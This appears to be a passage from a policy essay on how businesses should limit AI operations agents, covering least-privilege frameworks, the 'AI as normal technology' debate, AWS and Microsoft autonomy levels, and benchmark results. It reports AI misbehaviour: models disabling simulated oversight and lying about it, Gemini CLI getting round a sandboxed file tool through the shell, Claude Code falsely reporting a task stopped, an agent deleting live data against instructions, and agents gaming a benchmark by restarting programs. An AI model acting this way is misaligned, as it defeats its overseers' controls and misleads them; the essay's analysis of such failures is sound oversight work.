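None of these results rests on data about agents, but they help show where the disagreement lies. Gans has the stronger case for speed where people can reverse adoption, while Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that they can't. An agent's access rights are easy to withdraw at first but may become hard to withdraw later. That suggests adopting read-only agents quickly, to learn from them, and widening their rights slowly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, treats this kind of limited pilot as a third choice besides deploying and waiting.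 A pilot costs something, but it lets a business learn how the technology would work in its own organisation without a full commitment, which it can't learn by only waiting.

### Limiting access instead of measuring capability

Stix and colleagues offer a way to choose early limits without first settling what AI systems are capable of. Their framework distinguishes affordances, permissions, and deployment context, meaning what people use a system for and where they use it.

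Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if failures there could be severe and spread before anyone stopped them, because the surroundings are complex or there is little time to respond. Their initial list consists of critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They compare two AI systems in the military, one that only scans archival documents and converts them from one script to another, and one in active use in a targeting system. The environment is the same, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. It may be no more likely to malfunction, but a malfunction would probably do far more damage. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

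A system that can only read may still end up being used for high-stakes decisions. Suppose analysts first use the archive system to read old maps, then to identify buildings near a border, and eventually to suggest targets. Its permissions haven't changed, and a person still gives the order to fire, but a garbled place name could now get someone killed. An army that reviewed the system only when its permissions changed would miss this. This is one of the better reasons to start reviewing AI systems while they only retrieve information, and to repeat the review when their use changes, as Stix and colleagues recommend.

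The method for limiting affordances and permissions is to apply least privilege to each one separately. Stix and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. It doesn't need internet access, since it can take addresses from the contact list. It doesn't need to delete messages, since archiving them also tidies the inbox and lets the user recover them. It can see when the user is busy without seeing what the appointments are, and attach files from one folder without access to the whole disk. The last two limits restrict what the assistant can read, so they would be useful even for a system that can't act.

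The claim that officials can use this framework today rests on researchers' disagreement about which capabilities would allow an AI system to cause loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, and at what level they become dangerous. AI companies' thresholds differ too. For AI research, one of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while one of Google DeepMind's is whether a model has substantially sped up AI progress. Experts could take years to settle these questions, but an official can find out today whether an email assistant is able to delete messages. According to Apollo Research's summary of the playbook (2025), people can change such permissions "immediately".

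Restricting a system's permissions avoids most disputes about its capabilities, but not all of them. To complete the framework's accompanying checklist, people must judge what undesirable behaviour a permission would unlock, given the system's capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate people into granting it more access. Both judgements depend on what the system can do. Removing a permission that the task doesn't need requires neither judgement, but many tasks, such as repairs to a live server, do need dangerous permissions.

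Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to last, and they think future systems might persuade people to loosen them. This is partly why they want controls in place early. Apollo Research discusses avoiding or delaying the dangerous state, and building the capacity for monitoring and emergency response before highly advanced systems are widely used. Even a delay would help if people used the time well.

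### Writing rules blind

Critics can reply that people who write rules this early don't yet know what they are regulating. Parson lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities. Rules for such a technology may restrict too much or too little, and people can often get around them, as researchers did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. For example, a rule written for chatbots might forbid a language model to run commands on a server. An agent could comply and still change how the server runs by editing a settings file that another program reads and applies every night. The same rule might also forbid a harmless calculation.

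In separate work on regulating innovation, Gans finds many scenarios in which making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them in advance. Rivalry between countries may make early rules even worse. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that governments shape AI policy to gain an advantage over one another, often in the name of national security. A rule designed to hold back a competitor is unlikely to target a risk well. All of this lowers r in the decision rule.

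The best reply is that limits on access require little foresight about the model. A server that refuses every request to delete backups will refuse it from an old chatbot, a far more capable agent or an engineer. The restrictions that Google placed on its engineers' root access would also work on agents. Parson finds that the dilemma is milder when a technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar. Regulators may not understand a new industrial process, but they can measure known pollutants in its smoke. Deleted files, leaked data and altered logs are just as familiar to operators. A rule about access could therefore have a better than even chance of being well aimed, even if a rule about AI in general would not.

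The reply is much weaker for harms that depend on how people respond to the technology, which Parson counts among the hardest to control. Permission settings can't show that operators have stopped reading the logs themselves. An operator who pastes in every command the agent proposes in effect gives the agent all of his own access rights. To prevent that, a company would have to regulate its staff's habits, and it is much harder to know in advance which habits will matter.

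Research on recombinant DNA offers a precedent for acting early with very little knowledge. In the early 1970s, some scientists feared that organisms with recombined DNA could spread catastrophically. Researchers paused the work while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules, and the catastrophe did not happen. Parson thinks this may have been good risk management or luck. The pause was feasible because the researchers were a small, closely connected group who got much of their money from public funders. Pausing the use of agents is harder because any company with a server can give an agent a credential.

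Parson concludes that people who impose controls under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them later. A company can change an agent's credential in an afternoon, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute. The more detail legislators put into an early law, therefore, the more they have to get right the first time.

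## The case for ordinary safeguards and evidence first

People who trust ordinary safeguards put a lot of weight on the fact that a company can narrow an agent's credential in an afternoon. They would let companies hand work to agents under the rules that already govern access, backups and changes to live systems, then watch what goes wrong and tighten the rules where the evidence calls for it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They don't discuss system administrators, but most of their argument applies to them too.

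Narayanan and Kapoor's word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet and expect AI to change the world on that scale. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI as they would of any other tool, without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. This is partly a forecast and partly advice, which makes it awkward to test. If people did lose control, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody had followed their advice.

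### Slow adoption and many chances to refuse

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption, in which people and companies change how they work to use those products. Each stage has its own delays. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

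Safety concerns slow adoption further. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. Where mistakes can do such serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the large effects to take decades.

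Slow adoption matters for control because it gives people time and chances to intervene. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the same two authors, restates their thesis that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it. The release of a better model does not by itself affect the shop's server. Someone has to connect the model, issue it a credential and decide to stop paying the night shift, and can refuse at each step.

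Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as a sequence in which AI systems become more capable, gain power, and then escape human control. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, and would interrupt the sequence by keeping capable systems from gaining much power. Stix and colleagues also focus on a system's access and permissions, but they expect economic pressure to weaken the limits on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that pressure to preserve the limits, because badly controlled agents lose money.

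### Control without approving everything

This plan relies only a little on two popular methods, training a model so well that people can leave safety decisions to it and having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person asked to approve every action will end up approving actions without checking them, unless a less careful competitor wins first.

Most of what they recommend instead comes from older branches of engineering. On the server with the full disk, it might look like this:

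- *Least privilege*: the agent's credential works only in the debugging folder.
- *Reversible actions*: the agent moves files to a holding area, and the server deletes them a week later.
- *A circuit breaker*: the server suspends the credential if the agent removes more than 50 gigabytes in an hour.
- *A fail-safe*: if the agent crashes, detailed logging turns itself off.
- *Monitoring and auditing*: an alarm wakes the operator if orders stop, and once a month somebody checks a sample of the agent's work.

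The operator can use these safeguards without knowing whether the agent's aims are good. For this reason, the guide argues that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The safeguards do cost money, though. Moving a file to a holding area on the same disk frees no space, so the shop has to buy a second disk.

Several safeguards together are much stronger than one, provided they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But suppose all three always miss one kind of harmful action, perhaps deletions that look exactly like routine cleanup. If that kind makes up 5% of the total, at least one harmful action in twenty gets through.

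As agents take over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this with factories, where people once did the manual work and now monitor the assembly line, program the robots and respond to breakdowns. Google's engineers similarly stopped switching databases by hand and looked after Decider instead. On this forecast, agents also make many routine decisions, but people keep final authority.

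### Why companies would bother

This argument depends on companies using the safeguards even when they slow the agents down. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will provide most of the motive, and their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla's outcome was still undecided when they wrote. Four companies are a small sample, and regulators contributed to the results by taking away Cruise's licence.

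They acknowledge that markets don't always reward safety. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners to compete until regulation made them bear the cost. They think social media companies still have weak incentives to prevent harm, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

The argument that companies already have an incentive to prevent harm is convincing for accidents but much weaker for lost skills and dependence. If an agent erases a shop's database, the shop stops taking orders within minutes, the logs show which command did it, and the owner pays for the damage. But operators can gradually forget how to restore the database by hand without anything failing. Nobody can tell exactly when the skill was lost, and the company keeps saving money every month.

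Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that a company could become so large that its failure would cause others to fail. For example, if one agent controlled almost every consumer device, its mistakes could cause catastrophic data loss. They consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and would prevent it by spreading control among many companies.

### The view from the IT department

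Writers for IT managers put the case in more practical terms. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* advises applying proven governance and risk management methods and letting other companies make the first mistakes. The security firm TrustedSec argues in *Inheriting the Receipts* that companies can extend their existing controls to AI without reinventing any of them, for example by applying least privilege to agents as they do to every other account holder.

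For an operations team, this means access rights, backups and change management (testing, approving, scheduling and recording changes to live systems). Change management will catch many of an agent's mistakes, but not those of an agent nobody has registered. TrustedSec warns that AI may be making decisions inside applications that the IT and security teams never bought or approved, so a company has to start with an honest inventory of its AI use, which "will not be flattering".

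Practitioners were more cautious as recently as April 2025, when Stack Overflow's *Like self-driving cars, fully AI-automated sysadmins don't exist* ranked administrators' tasks on the car industry's scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation in all conditions). It placed repairs and shutdowns at Level 2, with a person firmly in charge, and placed no task at Level 5. The writer's colleagues had let an agent check whether software was healthy and recommend tools for fixing it, but they found the prospect of automatic fixes "a little bit terrifying" and avoided them.

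The author expected the levels to rise, and they have. By 2026, Anthropic had replaced a person's approval with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners were advising organisations on agents that could change live systems. Even in 2025, it was odd to rank configuration files at Level 4, close to full automation, because a wrong line in one can stop a server just as a bad repair can.

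### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for evidence also has risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with the added difficulty that the evidence can be out of date when it arrives. For example, by the time a two-year study of operators and their agents was finished, most companies would have replaced the agents it covered.

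In their February 2026 report, which used evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, a term they use only for severe cases, but showed early signs of some of those capabilities. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal at all costs had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents still failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

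The finding about longer tasks is probably the most out of date. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of the tasks that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate it more than triples in a year.

Experts were very divided. Some considered human extinction plausible. Others thought such catastrophes implausible, either because AI would never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report's writers also disagree among themselves. They included Kapoor, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

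The judgement also covers only what the report calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people in charge. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct events. Bengio and colleagues discuss this only in part, in a separate section on human autonomy. Someone can therefore accept that no AI system could have seized control in early 2026 and still worry about a retailer whose staff can't run its servers without AI.

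Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather the missing evidence by funding research on how people use and misuse AI, requiring reports of accidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They also want governments to count what they would learn from a policy as one of its benefits. They reject calculations that weigh the burden of a restriction against the probability of harm, because nobody has comparable past cases or a precise model from which to derive that probability. This objection is fair for a permanent loss of control over society, but less fair for a shop that can count how often its operator corrected the agent last year. A decision to wait also depends on a guess about the danger, even if nobody writes it down.

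### Resilience before restriction

People can prepare for AI failures while still putting evidence first. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, before they know which shock will come. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and more competition between AI suppliers. They recall the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. A retailer could similarly reduce its dependence on one AI supplier by keeping a second supplier's agent ready.

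In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they defend resilience against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary measures. They say such measures have three marks:

- They are precautionary, so they restrict people because of harms that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harms.
- They limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
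- They bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

They mainly argue against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so such limits would delay access only briefly, and governments would have to keep making them stricter. People dealt with internet worms without restricting access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, automated their testing and improved how they distributed fixes.

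Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the worms did enormous damage first, that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today, and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. This is a large admission, because even if resilience is the better policy, it won't make citizens safer if their government can't build it.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. It offers little direct guidance on an agent that oversteps the authority its own company gave it. The means of control in the same authors' 2025 essay are more useful for that.

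### When supervision is only nominal

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, from oversight, which means watching others act, with or without intervening. An operator who watches agent activity on a screen but could not stop the agent without stopping the business has oversight and very little control. This distinction is a problem for the forecast about human work, because many people could have jobs in "AI control" with little ability to start, limit or stop what agents do.

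The same could happen to managers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big decisions. The post questions whether "normal" is the right word for that.

People tend to trust automated answers too much. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

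Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this problem, so they propose that agents refer only risky or uncertain decisions to a person and keep their activity easy to read. They also expect the dangers of unsupervised work to naturally discourage managers from handing over too much. That is doubtful, because managers will hold back only if they notice the dangers. Regular exercises without the agent would also show a company whether its supervision is real.

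### When adoption is fast

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. Software is the hardest case for that claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, points to companies whose engineers now write very little code by hand, and to Claude Code, which wrote about 90% of its own code. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepted that AI's abilities in software engineering were advancing very rapidly, and that his own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

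Server operations might change faster than factories did. Operators already control servers by typing commands, which language models can write, so nobody has to rebuild anything. They can often test within minutes whether a repair worked. An ordinary business also needs no regulator's permission to give an agent administrator rights, though hospitals and banks face more obstacles.

The guide answers that "deployment is not diffusion". How many people have access to a tool matters less than how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. By this standard, a count of companies with agents shows little unless it also shows what those agents are permitted to change. But a few early adopters could matter a great deal if one of them runs a cloud service that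 thousands of businesses depend on.

Slow adoption also does not protect against an agent that is already in place. A commentary from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, is largely sympathetic to the normal-technology view but criticises it for only touching on the risks of scale and speed. An agent could repeat one mistake on a thousand servers before anybody read the first alert. Circuit breakers and staged changes can prevent this if somebody has set them up beforehand.

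### When the first failure comes too late

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that one failure could be enough, and that people already give AI access to consequential decisions. Its main example of such access, the US armed forces, doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they excluded military AI from it. The point about a single failure is harder to dismiss.

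A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent makes 3,000 changes without a serious mistake, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the agent's rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 1,000. If its agents make 10,000 changes a week, they could still make about ten serious mistakes a week. An agent may also behave differently in a trial than in real use. Bengio and colleagues found it had become more common for models to tell the two apart.

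Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They add that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Resilience also helps against unforeseen failures. An organization with a tested backup can survive its first harmful deletion and learn from it.

This makes it reasonable to wait for evidence where a company could recover from the first failure. But backups can't undo a leak of customer data or the death of a patient caused by a hospital's computers being down. Where such harm is possible, a company has to set some limits before it has the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they write that people "can and must" regulate new uses of AI where the consequences are serious.

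### What would count against it

According to the guide, a breakthrough in what AI can do should not make anyone more sceptical of the normal-technology view, because the view concerns what happens after invention. Much AI news therefore doesn't count against the view, but its authors accept that the rate of adoption could. They call it a key metric, and worry about adoption so fast that regulators can't intervene in time. If agents gained broad rights over power grids, payment systems and hospitals within two or three years, the forecast of slow adoption in high-stakes work would be wrong.

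They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In July 2026, Narayanan still thought the framework was correct "unless and until" something like that makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that is easier to check, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes this with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. By that account, language models had already passed the median public forecaster but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress. On the institute's trend line, they would match the best forecasters by mid-2027.

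The prediction would be refuted if AI clearly outperformed people, but not if it only matched them. A clear AI lead would also cast doubt on the belief that people with good tools are already close to the limit in most kinds of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be able to supervise advanced AI partly because they hold this belief.

The most useful evidence on whether agents will displace operators would come from what companies do after accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control. That prediction would have failed if companies kept expanding the access rights of agents that repeatedly destroyed data, and lost no customers over it. A single accident, such as the one in which a coding agent erased a company's live data against explicit instructions, can't settle the question. Knowing what access the company gave its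 agents a year later would help more.

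## How far agents have moved from retrieving to operating

The case for early limits depends on agents still going through a stage when they only explain and propose. For almost nine months, Amazon's operations agent offered customers only this mode, and it is still the default. Coding agents that run on engineers' own computers mostly skipped this stage.

### Amazon's agent gets write access

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, released a preview of AWS DevOps Agent on 2 December 2025. The agent began investigating as soon as an alarm went off. According to AWS (2025), it guided teams towards a repair and recommended improvements. AWS told customers to give it read-only permissions and to avoid any that would let it modify or delete resources. In the terms of the shop's full-disk example, the agent explained and proposed.

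At its general release on 31 March 2026, AWS's agent could now investigate systems outside Amazon's cloud and suggest fixes to a company's code, but it still left repairs to people. AWS (2026) overstated what it did by advertising a teammate that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents". As late as July, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026), the agent handled a blocked network connection by reading the firewall's logs and settings, identifying the change that had caused the problem, and presenting a plan for review.

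AWS gave the agent write access on 25 August 2026, according to the product's release notes, *What's new*. Customers could now let it take "directed actions", meaning operations that an operator explicitly asks for. Read-only actions were on by default, but customers had to enable those that create or modify anything. The one earlier exception was GitHub, where many companies keep their code. Since May, customers had been able to connect the agent to it with both read and write access.

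AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (June 2026), which sets the permissions for these actions, allows nearly every operation across AWS services. It excludes nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, so the agent cannot create users or edit their permissions. A customer who wants to allow less has to write a narrower policy.

In practice the agent has far fewer rights than that. Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days after its release and explained AWS's other restrictions in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. When an operator approves an operation, the agent gets a temporary credential that covers only that operation on the resources concerned. The agent can run only operations on AWS's supported list. Some operations, such as deleting a server, a database table or a storage bucket, fail even with approval because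 AWS wants people to do them with their own credentials.

Takayama broke two test systems on purpose. In the first, Takayama removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included putting the rule back, but that operation was not on AWS's list, so the agent could not do it. In the second, the application had lost a network route. The agent proposed a new one, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered.

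These restrictions give a careless approver some protection. If the shop's agent proposed deleting the orders table and the operator approved it without checking, the deletion would still fail. But turning off the nightly backup is a settings change, and if AWS supports that operation, only the operator can stop it.

AWS relaunched the product as AWS Ops Agent in December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). AWS says the agent now proposes the exact operation, the resource it will change and the steps to reverse it, and runs nothing until someone approves. In a year, the agent had moved up one level, from proposing to acting on approval.

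The agent also does everything except give the approval. It starts investigating by itself when an alarm goes off, writes the plan, carries it out and checks that the problem has gone. In a routine incident, the operator may do no more than read one summary and press one button, and Anthropic's paid testers did this kind of review badly.

All of this concerns what customers can switch on, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly ask how many have done so. Some large companies are cautious. Delta Air Lines said at the AWS conference that its agents work under human supervision, and Cox Automotive said it had paused its wider use of AI to build identity controls and guardrails first. Still, the decision rule for early limits depended partly on whether agents would get wider rights within months or within a decade, and AWS gave customers the option to grant those rights within months.

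### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft sells a rival product, Azure SRE Agent. Its general advice to engineers who use agents on its Azure cloud, Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, has almost the same four levels as the full-disk example: inform, suggest, execute on approval and execute autonomously. The highest level that an action should reach depends on whether people can fully undo it and how far the harm would spread if it went wrong. For the shop, that might work out as follows:

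| Can people undo it? | How far could harm spread? | Highest level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not far | Acting alone | Compressing an old log file |
| Yes | Some way | Acting on approval | Moving the database to a spare machine |
| No | Not far | Acting on approval | Deleting the debugging log |
| No | Some way or very far | Proposing only | Deleting the transaction logs |

A company can raise the limit for an action by making it reversible. If the company keeps deleted logs for a week before erasing them, the agent can clear the debugging log on its own.

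Microsoft isn't quite consistent about who carries out the actions in the last row. It classifies them, including changes to firewall rules and people's access rights, as actions for a person to perform. But its list of control points seems to allow an agent to make such changes once a person has authorized them. An operator who makes the change has one more chance to notice a mistake than one who only approves it.

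Microsoft expects most everyday work to stay at the two lower levels "for the first months" while teams gain confidence and collect records of what their agents do. Companies are then supposed to grant more autonomy as evidence accumulates. The information-only stage is therefore a trial period, though Microsoft does not specify how much evidence should end it. It tells companies to record which level they chose for each use, why they chose it and when they will review it. Without this record, an agent could move up a level because nobody remembered why it was at the lower one.

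### Agents with their user's full rights

A company can keep its operations agent read-only and still have other agents that change its servers. For example, an engineer can ask a coding agent on a laptop to fix a server's disk, and the agent usually works with whatever access the engineer has. Microsoft says the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, works this way in a local session.

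Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined what protects a computer from such an agent. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of the operating system runs. Ordinary programs run in ring 3 and have to go through that core to get access to files, memory or the network. Li and colleagues argue that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work, because they manage files, start programs, use the network and keep records between sessions. They looked in agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks.

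Of the 116 items, only 11 had carried over essentially intact. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent could get around. Another 14 worked differently, and 65, or 56%, were missing. Most of the missing items were protections, such as limits on how much memory or money a task can use, a way to undo a half-finished series of steps, and a log that the agent cannot alter.

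Agents have their user's full rights partly because they have no separate identity. Li and colleagues also give a historical reason. Operating system designers added protections in response to attacks and learned to assume that any program might be hostile. Agent developers instead treated the model as a cooperative part of the product, and added file access, commands, memory and extensions one at a time within about three years. The user's request, web pages and log files all enter the same model, which cannot reliably tell instructions from information but acts with the user's full rights.

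Approval prompts and sandboxes, which confine a program to part of the computer, narrow those rights but can leave gaps. In one experiment, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had a file tool that could not write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the command line to write a file there anyway, in four of them after the file tool had refused. In another experiment, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task that was still running.

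The count of missing protections is less reliable than the experiments. Li and colleagues tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms and had to change their verdict on two. For 84 others, they relied on their own analysis of documentation and design. "Missing" means only that they found no equivalent.

They also studied agents on developers' machines and found that these lacked some protections that Amazon's operations agent has. Amazon's agent has its own role, gets a fresh credential for each approved operation, and leaves a record in a separate AWS log under the approving operator's name. A company that forbade this product but let its engineers run coding agents with the engineers' own keys would probably be less safe. A rule about information-only systems would therefore have to cover developers' machines too.

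### How well agents find and repair faults

The most impressive performance figures come from the vendor. AWS reported in March 2026 that repair times fell by up to 75% for customers and partners in the preview, with 94% accuracy in finding the cause. It did not give the number of incidents, and "up to" describes the best result. One customer, Western Governors University, resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, but nobody can verify that estimate.

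AWS has also changed the cause it gives for a fault in one of its success stories. In March, it wrote that the agent had traced the fault, at the restaurant software company Zenchef, to incorrect server permissions. On its product page, AWS now attributes the fault to a bug in new code, though the account mentions the same hackathon and includes the same quotation from a manager. AWS may have corrected an error, but the conflicting accounts make its 94% figure harder to trust.

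University researchers built *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test that outsiders can inspect. It runs realistic applications on live servers and breaks them in 90 ways, with faults ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk. An agent has up to 30 minutes, during which it can read logs and measurements and run commands. It first submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

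Each agent attempted every problem three times, then repeated this with harmless disturbances added, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. Stratus is a research agent built for operations work, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
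| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, and Li and colleagues had already used GPT-6.1 in their experiments, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The choice of model also matters a lot, since Stratus did about twice as well with the stronger of its two models.

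Agents may keep making the same kinds of mistake after these scores are out of date. On the thirteen problems involving failures that the earlier benchmarks had not covered, the three stronger combinations got both parts right only 15% to 28% of the time. When a disk was returning occasional errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling and never suggested examining the disk. This is some evidence for the earlier doubt about whether agents will become reliable at unfamiliar repairs.

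This evidence is limited, because thirteen problems with three attempts each make only 39 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of them without disturbances and in 19 with them. The disturbances probably did not help, so the difference of eight runs may be mostly chance.

Agents also repaired faults that they had misunderstood. When Claude Code's diagnosis was wrong, its repair still worked 54% of the time, compared with 84% when the diagnosis was right. Sometimes an agent noticed that the problem persisted and tried another explanation, and sometimes it applied a standard remedy for a symptom it recognised, without finding the cause. The second approach can be enough on easier tests. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared.

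### One repair and a year of service

In a benchmark problem, somebody tells the agent that a freshly built system has a fault, and nobody uses the system after the agent has finished. An operator who runs a service for a year also has to decide whether anything is wrong, deal with the side effects of earlier repairs, and prevent future faults. SREGym can check whether a repair worked, but not whether it will cause problems later.

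One group of its problems shows why the history of a system matters. An application might wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer before trying again, up to 30 times. This may work for months, until heavy traffic briefly slows the servers and requests time out. The application's retries then overload the servers and keep them slow after the traffic eases. In these problems, the agents usually found the faulty application setting, but none also identified the server limit it interacted with. An operator who had run the service from the start might have questioned the 50-millisecond timeout long before the traffic rose.

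Even small error rates add up over many steps. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports a calculation by AWS chief executive Matt Garman, who was launching a product that checks agents' actions against fixed rules. He said an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The calculation actually gives nearly 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

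This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins everything and that nobody corrects it. In SREGym, agents did correct some of their own mistakes. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Over a year, then, whether somebody notices a mistake in time and can undo it matters at least as much as how often the agent makes one.

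If the shop has two incidents a week and its agent repairs 75.6% of them, as Claude Code did, the agent will fail about 25 times a year. The shop can't predict which nights those will be, so it needs somebody on call every night. An agent that succeeded 98% of the time would fail about twice a year, and the owner might then drop the night shift. A moderate improvement in the agent could therefore have a large effect on the operator's job.

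### Tasks have moved before jobs

AWS's customers mostly describe work their staff no longer have to do. An engineer at United Airlines says the company used to begin an incident call at three in the morning, but now the answers are ready. Zenchef's engineers were able to stay at their hackathon. AWS also promises that an investigation can continue "without paging a domain expert at 2 AM", in which case the agent has taken over a decision as well as a task.

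None of these customers says it has cut operations jobs, and the time saved can be small compared with the size of a company. According to MarketBeat, Cox Automotive said more than 173 AI-powered processes had saved it over 20,000 hours in a year. At 2,000 hours per person, that is about ten full-time jobs at a company whose engineering team alone has 8,000 people. Most of the saved hours probably came from work outside operations, so the figure for operations staff would be smaller.

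National figures cannot settle this yet either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for administrators starts from 2024, before Amazon's agent was on sale.

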